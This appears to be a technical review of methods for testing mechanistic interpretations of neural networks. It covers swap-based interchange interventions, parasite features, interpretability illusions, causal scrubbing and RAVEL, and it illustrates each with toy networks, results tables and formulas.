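They tested the idea by replacing the usual linear last step of a small transformer with a non-linear one and training it to divide whole numbers modulo 97. In some runs, the model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. A non-linear last step therefore allows non-linear encoding but does not require it.

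The theorem is nearly true by definition, because it covers only properties that a linear step can read. Between the linear steps, a transformer's MLP layers combine many directions non-linearly, so a variable that only an MLP layer uses does not have to lie along a single direction. The argument is therefore stronger for information that the model is about to output than for the intermediate variables of an algorithm.

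### Linear maps can mislead too

In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that restricting the search to linear maps does not remove the problem. They started with an English language model and a rule that English doesn't have: the verb should be "is" after "the man next to the counter" and "are" after "the woman next to the counter". No competent model follows this rule, so a search for it should find nothing.

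Suppose the layer has an idle neuron g that is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" but has no outgoing weights. Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is above 0. Since both subjects are singular, n is −1 for both. We now describe the layer by g and n − g, which is an invertible linear change of coordinates, and swap g:

| | g | n − g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base ("man") | −1 | 0 | −1 | is |
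| Source ("woman") | 1 | −2 | −1 | is |
| Base with g from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |

The swap changes the verb exactly as the invented rule predicts, even though the model never uses g. The link between gender and number comes only from the choice of coordinates, because raising g while holding n − g fixed also raises n. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, which joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

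In this example, a rotation can raise n by at most 1, to 0, which is not enough. If the idle neuron had values of −2 and 2, a rotation would be enough. The paper proves that a parasite feature exists for linear maps whenever the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction reliably steers the output. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

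In real models, the researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the layer, then allowed a further linear map on two of the coordinates. With these maps, they found the invented rule for gender and verbs in Pythia-1B and a carried 1 in Llama-3.1 8B. The MIB benchmark had produced no convincing evidence for the carried 1. Swapping this variable should change the answer by 10 when only one of the two sums has a carry.

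Several checks suggest that the carried 1 is a parasite feature as well. The researchers moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Inputs with a carry differed from inputs without one along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 only when activations moved along the other diagonal. By contrast, the model does use whether a subject is singular or plural, and inputs of each kind already lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

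Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1. This is not conclusive because, as the researchers acknowledge, other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a removed one. The same information about the carry could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as a step in addition.

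The paper defines a parasite feature as one that joins two "causally independent" directions, but it gives only informal conditions for independence, which weakens the account. Informal conditions are enough for gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar task may not know which quantities should be related.

### Counting the interpretations of one small network

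So far the extra algorithms have depended on a change of coordinates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty without changing coordinates in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1.

They interpreted it in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They listed every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for cells that pass every swap.

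The first method produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second was tried by hand with only two of the many algorithms that compute XOR. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways between them.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match between cells and an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

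These counts overstate the conflict in one respect. Méloux and colleagues treat two interpretations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But both locations can be correct, because a network can compute a variable in one layer and pass it on to the next. Alpaca seems to do this with its price comparisons.

The tasks also have very few inputs. XOR has four, so a cell needs to pass only sixteen swaps. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell significantly as the number of gates increased to about four. This suggests that richer tasks leave less room for alternatives. But a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. The researchers kept those layers to three neurons each so they could enumerate the circuits, and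 we can't infer from the result how many would fit a large language model.

### Does an interpretation need to be the only one?

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an interpretation be unique. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or with Hamilton's, which use different quantities and make the same predictions. If someone wants an interpretation only to predict or control a network, any interpretation that does so reliably is good enough.

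In the AND network, copying a certain coordinate transfers b, and copying b − a transfers whether a equals b. These two interpretations describe different interventions, and both are true. They conflict only if each is also taken to describe the one procedure that the network follows.

Sometimes people care about that stronger claim. If two algorithms behave alike on every tested input but differ on others, a decision about whether to rely on the network may depend on which is correct. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone is enough to choose between explanations, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more part. They suggest that researchers should also show that the components left out of an interpretation have no causal role, and should combine several independent kinds of evidence.

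A unique match would not be enough either. Sutter and colleagues point out that a network and an algorithm could match in only one way, and that match could still be a parasite feature.

### When two interpretations are the same

Some of the many interpretations differ only in notation. Zaghw and colleagues prove exactly which changes of coordinates preserve every abstraction built on a given set of cells. We can make invertible changes within a cell, and we can reorder the coordinates if we update the cells and value maps to match. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve the one we are interested in.

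For example, suppose one cell holds the bits x1 and x2, and its variable records whether they differ. Another cell holds x3 and x4. If we flip both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1, we mix the two cells, but we don't change whether x1 and x2 differ, so the variable keeps its value. A variable that recorded the value of x1 would change whenever x3 is 1.

Comparing interpretations of two different networks is harder, because they have no coordinates in common. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such network, so the paper estimates the answer from samples:

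1. Take two models and find the parts of each that do not affect the task.
2. Alter those parts to produce variants that should have the same interpretation as the original.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into those of its variant, and into those of the other model.
4. Repeat, and count how often the variant is the closer match.

If the models share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

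The researchers tested the method on models with known algorithms. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each procedure. Pairs of models with the same procedure had high scores. Models with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting models, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

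They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of all sizes use another. The scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

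This second experiment has an alternative explanation, because models in one family have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The experiment with known algorithms is less open to this objection, since the 100 models for each procedure varied in design. To use the method, we also need to know which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task, so we have to do some interpretation first. And the method can show that two models have the same interpretation without showing what that interpretation is.

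### Requiring structure and behaviour to agree

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard for a single model. They separate a model's structure, meaning its parts and how they connect, from the functions that those parts compute. One can explain a part by its place in the structure or by its behaviour, and they require the two explanations to be the same. In their notation,

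I_S = I_C ∘ ·,

where · gives the function that each part computes, I_C explains functions and I_S explains parts. A label based only on structure may be wrong about what the part does. An explanation based only on behaviour may describe the right answers without saying how the model reaches them.

A vague explanation could satisfy this equation, since "a mathematical function" is true of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could rebuild the function of each part from its explanation, to within a chosen error. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. Their preference comes from the minimum description length principle, which adds up two costs:

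total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

They set a limit on the error and then minimise the length of the explanation, rather than trading error against length. This may require dividing the model into new parts. In their example, a network recognises both an animal and its colour, and its layers appear to mix the two tasks. If the network can be rewritten as two separate parts with the same overall behaviour, a short description of each part is enough.

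We could apply the same principle to changes of coordinates by counting the length of the map as part of the explanation. This would strongly disfavor the map that finds O in the AND network, because that map needs an arbitrary destination for each of twelve mixed pairs, and the list of destinations would grow with the square of the number of inputs. The map for V1 and V2 needs only an angle, but the map for E is almost as short, so length gives only a slight reason to prefer V1 and V2. The result also depends on the language we write the explanation in, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that this language varies with the reader's aims and background.

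## Testing whether an assigned meaning is faithful

A cell can score well on swaps even if its assigned meaning is wrong. For example, the swap may change the answer by a route the network doesn't normally use, or the cell may carry variables besides the intended one. IIA alone doesn't reveal these errors, and each needs its own test.

### A swap that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with one input, x, and three hidden neurons:

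- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- output = 0 · h1 + 2 · h2 + 1 · h3

The output is always x, which is passed to it through h3. The neuron h1 also equals x, but it is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero. The neuron h2 is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 on every input.

Now suppose a researcher picks as the cell the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which is v = (1, 1, 0) / √2. A swap along v replaces the base's activation with

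h(base) + ( v · h(source) − v · h(base) ) v.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds 2 to both h1 and h2, which gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if v carried x, but the swap did not change h3. The inputs differ along v because of h1, while the swap changes the output through h2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The parasite features described earlier combine two unrelated directions in the same way.

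To detect the problem, they split a direction into a part that the next step uses and a part that it discards. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix that outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are discarded. If a swap depends on the discarded part, swapping along the used part alone should have much less effect.

They applied this test to sentences like the one about Mary and John, using DAS to find a direction for the position of the repeated name. They searched an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream just after it. For the residual stream, they counted a direction as readable if it reached three attention heads known to use the information. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, each swap removed, and what share of answers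 it changed.

| What the swap copies | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the residual stream passes the test, but the one in the MLP fails. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They therefore expect to find such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that share information through the residual stream, whatever the MLP has learned.

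Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test would reject even h3. The readable part of h3's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, a swap on h3 gives 5, but they calculate that a swap on its readable part gives only 1.8.

That figure depends on leaving the readable part shorter than length 1. The original test rescales it to length 1, which makes the output 5, so h3 passes. (A footnote in the reply says rescaling would increase the loss, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.) However, v also passes the rescaled test. This small network's output reads only one direction, so the readable parts of h3 and v are identical once they have the same length. Without rescaling, both fail. The test can't distinguish h3 from v here with or without rescaling, though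 it can in an MLP whose output matrix reads hundreds of directions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that ordinary activations usually vary along ignored directions, so a good cell may contain some of them. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the swap changed only about 4 percent of answers. A preference measured in log-odds can halve when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the log-odds measure is still useful because several components often share a task, and three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

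The reply is right that requiring high IIA would have excluded the MLP direction. But the experiment with random weights is hard to reconcile with the reply's claim that such directions are discoveries about how the network works. The two groups agree on more than their papers suggest. Both found a good direction for the name's position in the residual stream, and both want cells tested on new examples.

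They also disagree about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared when Makelov and colleagues swapped only the readable part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and only had to make the model give the source's answer, so it probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

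### A swap that creates an unusual activation

In the four-bit network, swapping h1 alone sometimes produced the activation (1, 1) in the cell {h1, h2}, which no input produces. Swapping the complete cell never creates an activation that doesn't occur on ordinary inputs, because each of the two cells has three possible activations and all nine combinations occur on ordinary inputs.

Swapping coordinates between a trained network's activations rarely keeps all the results within the natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such swaps will eventually leave that range for almost any shape it has, the exception being a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives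 (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from the centre. In the paper's experiments with three common methods, including Boundless DAS, the altered activations differed measurably from natural ones.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. A change that all later layers ignore can't affect the output, so it does no harm to a claim about the output. But an unusual activation can also switch on neurons that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of four coordinates, p, q, r and s, which feeds three ReLU neurons. The network answers A if the three neurons add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. It has four ordinary activations:

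- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

A researcher might try to turn a B into an A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A. But the entire sum comes from the third neuron, max(0, p + q − r − s), which is 0 for all four ordinary activations, so the success is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. Swapping a vector instead of adding one can cause the same problem if the result is outside the natural range.

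The side effects may also appear only when something else in the input changes. In an extended version of the example, the same altered activation produces answer A in one context and a third answer, C, in another. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing swaps in several contexts and reporting how far the swaps move activations from the natural range.

They also tried to keep swaps closer to that range. For each swap, they averaged natural activations from inputs with the variable values that the swap was supposed to produce. During the search, they penalised the distance between the swapped activation and this average. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS on a seven-billion-parameter model kept its IIA while the swapped activations became more natural. In artificial data with ten classes, cells found with the penalty also worked better on classes left out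 of the search. However, a swap can still switch on a silent neuron when the distance is smaller, and the researchers have no general method for recognising harmful cases.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic check. It summarises a component's ordinary activations by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how unusual an altered activation a is by

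D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ).

By default, it flags activations with D above 2. It labels a flagged activation harmful if the intervention's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores. But for normally distributed activations with 768 coordinates, D is typically about 28, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly every ordinary activation. A correct swap should also have a large effect, so effect size alone can't show that an intervention used an abnormal route.

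### A cell that carries more than one variable

A swap meant to change a city's continent should leave its language unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests for this. For example, after a swap copies the continent from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there.

The benchmark covers cities (the part that MIB uses), Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. It has three scores:

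- Cause = the share of swaps that give the target attribute the source's value
- Iso = the share of swaps that leave another attribute at the base's value, averaged over the other attributes
- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Huang and colleagues also introduced multi-task DAS, a version of DAS that trains for both aims at once. The table gives the Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B at the best layer.

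| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. If the model answers every original question correctly, a swap that does nothing has an Iso of 100 and a Cause of at least 0, so it scores at least 50. The autoencoder features scored lower than that. It is therefore important to report Cause and Iso separately.

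A low Iso can also result from how the model stores information, rather than from a fault in the method. All five methods that used labelled examples had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. The model may store some attributes together, in which case no cell of the permitted kind would change one without changing the other.

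### A hypothesis that leaves something out

In the four-bit network, swaps on {h1, h2} leave h3 and h4 at their base values, so they give an IIA of 100 percent no matter how little we know about those two neurons. An ordinary swap therefore can't test whether the rest of the layer is irrelevant, or whether it carries only the information the hypothesis assigns to it.

Causal scrubbing does test such claims. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the method in 2022. An ordinary swap should change the answer in a predicted way, but causal scrubbing makes only those replacements that should leave the answer alone if the hypothesis is right:

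1. State which cells carry which variables, and which parts of the network are irrelevant.
2. Run the network on an input, but replace each cell's activation with the one from a random other input that has the same value for that cell's variable.
3. Replace each irrelevant part with its activation from any random input.
4. Measure how much of the network's original performance remains.

In a network with several layers, researchers apply these replacements at every step of the hypothesised algorithm, so one run may combine activations from many inputs.

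For the input 1, 0, 0, 0, Y1 is False, Y2 is True and the answer is False. We can replace the activation of {h1, h2} with its value on 0, 1, 1, 0, where Y1 is also False, and the activation of {h3, h4} with its value on 1, 1, 1, 1, where Y2 is also True. The hidden activation becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and the answer is still False. Every such combination gives the correct answer, so accuracy stays at 100 percent.

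Suppose someone claims that h3 alone carries Y2 and that h4 is irrelevant. Swaps on {h1, h2} would still be perfect. But causal scrubbing would take h3 from an input with the same Y2 and h4 from any input, and accuracy would fall to 65.6 percent.

However, a hypothesis that gives every activation its own meaning permits no replacements between different activations, so it passes the test without explaining anything. A good result is informative only if the hypothesis allows many replacements. Because those replacements mix inputs freely, they can also produce unnatural activations, and Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that produce them by design. A drop in performance might then come from the unnatural activations rather than from a wrong hypothesis.

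### An average that hides where the interpretation fails

An average IIA can hide which inputs an interpretation gets wrong, as the failures of {h1} showed. The groups of sentences that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT separated the inputs, but a single failed swap could exclude a sentence, and the method couldn't classify new sentences.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, allow a few failed swaps and add a classifier:

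1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Choose a cell for a variable.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions. Then find a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to this group, which they call a bucket.

They applied this to Gemma-2 2B, using lists of ten people who each fill a container with a drink. In a similar task, order of appearance had worked poorly in the middle of a list. They tested the hypothesis that the model looks up an item by its position. Only 24 percent of pairs were connected, and the well-interpreted bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last one. On new inputs, a classifier that used only the position in the list selected a set with an IIA of 90 percent, and one that used sparse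 autoencoder features reached 98 percent. Researchers had previously seen this pattern by plotting the results for each position, but the method found it without anyone specifying where to look.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute

answer = (p and q) or r,

where p, q and r each compare two of the six input tokens. They began with a hypothesis that had only one variable, the answer itself, and found a cell for it with an IIA of about 78 percent. The inputs split into those for which "p and q" was False and those for which it was True. This makes sense if the cell holds only r, because the answer equals r whenever "p and q" is False. If p, q and r are independent and each is True half the time, such a cell should have an IIA of 81 percent, close to the measured figure.

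Li and colleagues therefore added "p and q" to the algorithm. When they repeated the procedure on a cell for that variable, it separated p from q. They describe this as recovering the hypothesis "from scratch", which is too strong, because they used labels for p, q and r to help recognise the groups. Still, it shows how researchers can use a failed interpretation to find the next one to try.

A high score within a bucket can also fail to show that a cell is faithful. Using multi-task DAS on Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers looked for a cell that represents a city's language, but its IIA on new examples was only 14.3 percent. The method then found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98 percent. The researchers conclude that the cell is faithful within each language. But if the base and source cities are both English-speaking,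 the predicted answer is "English" with or without the swap, so a cell that did nothing would also pass. The same problem arises in the previous experiment for inputs where "p and q" is True, because the answer is then always True.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain a network using different algorithms for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, x, y and z. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, x + y fitted better than the other partial sums, but no hypothesis about a single number or partial sum was fully accurate. The network might have added x and y for some inputs but not yet for others.

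A combined algorithm assigns every input to one of several simple algorithms, or to a trivial one that has only the final answer as its variable. The trivial algorithm always passes but explains nothing. The researchers therefore report two numbers:

- faithfulness = the IIA among the inputs assigned to each algorithm
- strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm / all inputs).

To assign the inputs, they take each algorithm in turn and add inputs to its group while the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the largest group and repeat with the remaining inputs.

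The clearest results come from a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not True and False)". When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 100 percent, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75 percent and another 88 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, every algorithm, single or combined, covered all the inputs.

Part of these gains comes from the method itself, because the researchers used the same swaps to assign inputs to groups and to score the result, and they scored only swaps between inputs in the same group. A combined algorithm would be more convincing if it had a simple rule for assigning inputs, like the rule about position in the list, and if it predicted the results of swaps that the researchers had not used to find it.

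### Too few swaps, or swaps chosen to fit

Large networks allow far more swaps than anyone can run, so a reported IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity adds a margin of error. The researcher first has to state which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. For n randomly drawn swaps, the true average then lies, with probability 1 − δ, within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

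of the measured one. With δ = 0.05, a thousand swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, the true value lies within every interval from the first swap onwards. A simple version replaces δ in the formula with 6δ / (π²n²). These amounts add up to δ over all n, so the guarantee holds even if the researcher checks after every swap, but the margin for a thousand swaps grows to 9.5 points.

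A second version adjusts to how much the results vary, and usually needs 10 to 30 times fewer swaps. In one test, Asiaee compared a classifier of handwritten digits with a smaller copy that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer. The simple version needed 1,141 swaps to establish that the two networks agreed at least 90 percent of the time, and the adaptive version needed 64. In simulations, the adaptive intervals contained the true value in 93 to 100 percent of runs. Asiaee describes this as always meeting the promised level, but 93 percent would fall short if that level was 95 percent, as in the paper's other experiments.

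Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that are likely to fail. Simply averaging the results would then make the interpretation look worse than it is. Asiaee corrects for this by multiplying each result by

weight = probability of the swap under the stated claim / probability with which the researcher drew it.

This keeps the average tied to the original claim. Someone who tries K cells and reports the best can correct for this simply by using δ/K for each cell, which widens all the intervals.

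The choice of swaps can matter much more than the margin of error. When each of the 256 neurons had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the small digit classifier agreed with the original 99 percent of the time. With a 50 percent chance, agreement fell to 69 percent. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to its own swap rate. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several kinds of swap.

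The guarantee covers the estimate but not whether the cell has the right meaning. For example, a certificate for the direction v in the network at the start of this section would show an IIA of 100 percent.

### Networks with known algorithms

Most of these tests look for signs of error, because nobody knows the right interpretation of a trained language model. Researchers can check a method more directly on a network whose algorithm they chose.

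Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher then knows which part of the network computes each variable and can check whether a search finds that part. However, compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Their variables tend to have their own coordinates, so a method that relies on this separation may work on a compiled network but fail on a trained one.

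Interchange intervention training, described earlier, produces weights that are less artificial, but it doesn't stop the network from also computing the answer outside the chosen cell. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, uses a stricter version that also penalises the network if parts outside the planted algorithm affect its output. This makes it safer to treat that algorithm as the correct description of how the network works.

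Success on networks with planted algorithms is evidence that a method works, but not that any particular interpretation found with it is correct. The planted algorithms are also usually small, so a method that recovers them may still go wrong in a model that does thousands of things at once.

Untrained networks provide the opposite check, since they have no learned algorithm to find. As described earlier, flexible maps can reach a high IIA even on these networks. A researcher can therefore run the same search, with the same settings and amount of data, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the IIA is equally high, the solution probably came from the search rather than the model. A low score on the random copy is reassuring but not conclusive, because parasite features, for example, can exploit directions that exist only because of training.

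### What to report

An interpretation is easier to judge if its report says what the researchers tested and what a useless cell would have scored. Here is such a report for the four-bit network:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesised algorithm | Y1 = (a equals b), Y2 = (c equals d), answer = (Y1 equals Y2) |
| Cells | {h1, h2} for Y1 and {h3, h4} for Y2, with no change of coordinates |
| How the cells were chosen | By hand, from the weights |
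| Swaps tested | All 256 pairs of base and source for each cell, so there is no margin of error |
| IIA | 100 percent for each cell |
| IIA of a swap with no effect | 50 percent |
| Unusual activations | None, because all nine combinations of the cells' activations occur on ordinary inputs |
| Effect on other variables | A swap on one cell leaves the other unchanged |
| Accuracy under causal scrubbing | 100 percent |
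| Known gaps | The activation (1, 1) has no meaning in either cell |
| Rivals ruled out | No part of the layer can stand for "a equals c" |

If researchers used a search to find the cell in a trained model, they should report the kind of map the search allowed, how many layers and cell sizes they tried, and the score from the same search on a model with random weights. They should also explain how the inputs used for the final score differ from those used in the search. Where swaps fail, they should describe the inputs involved, so that readers can tell whether the interpretation covers the cases they care about.
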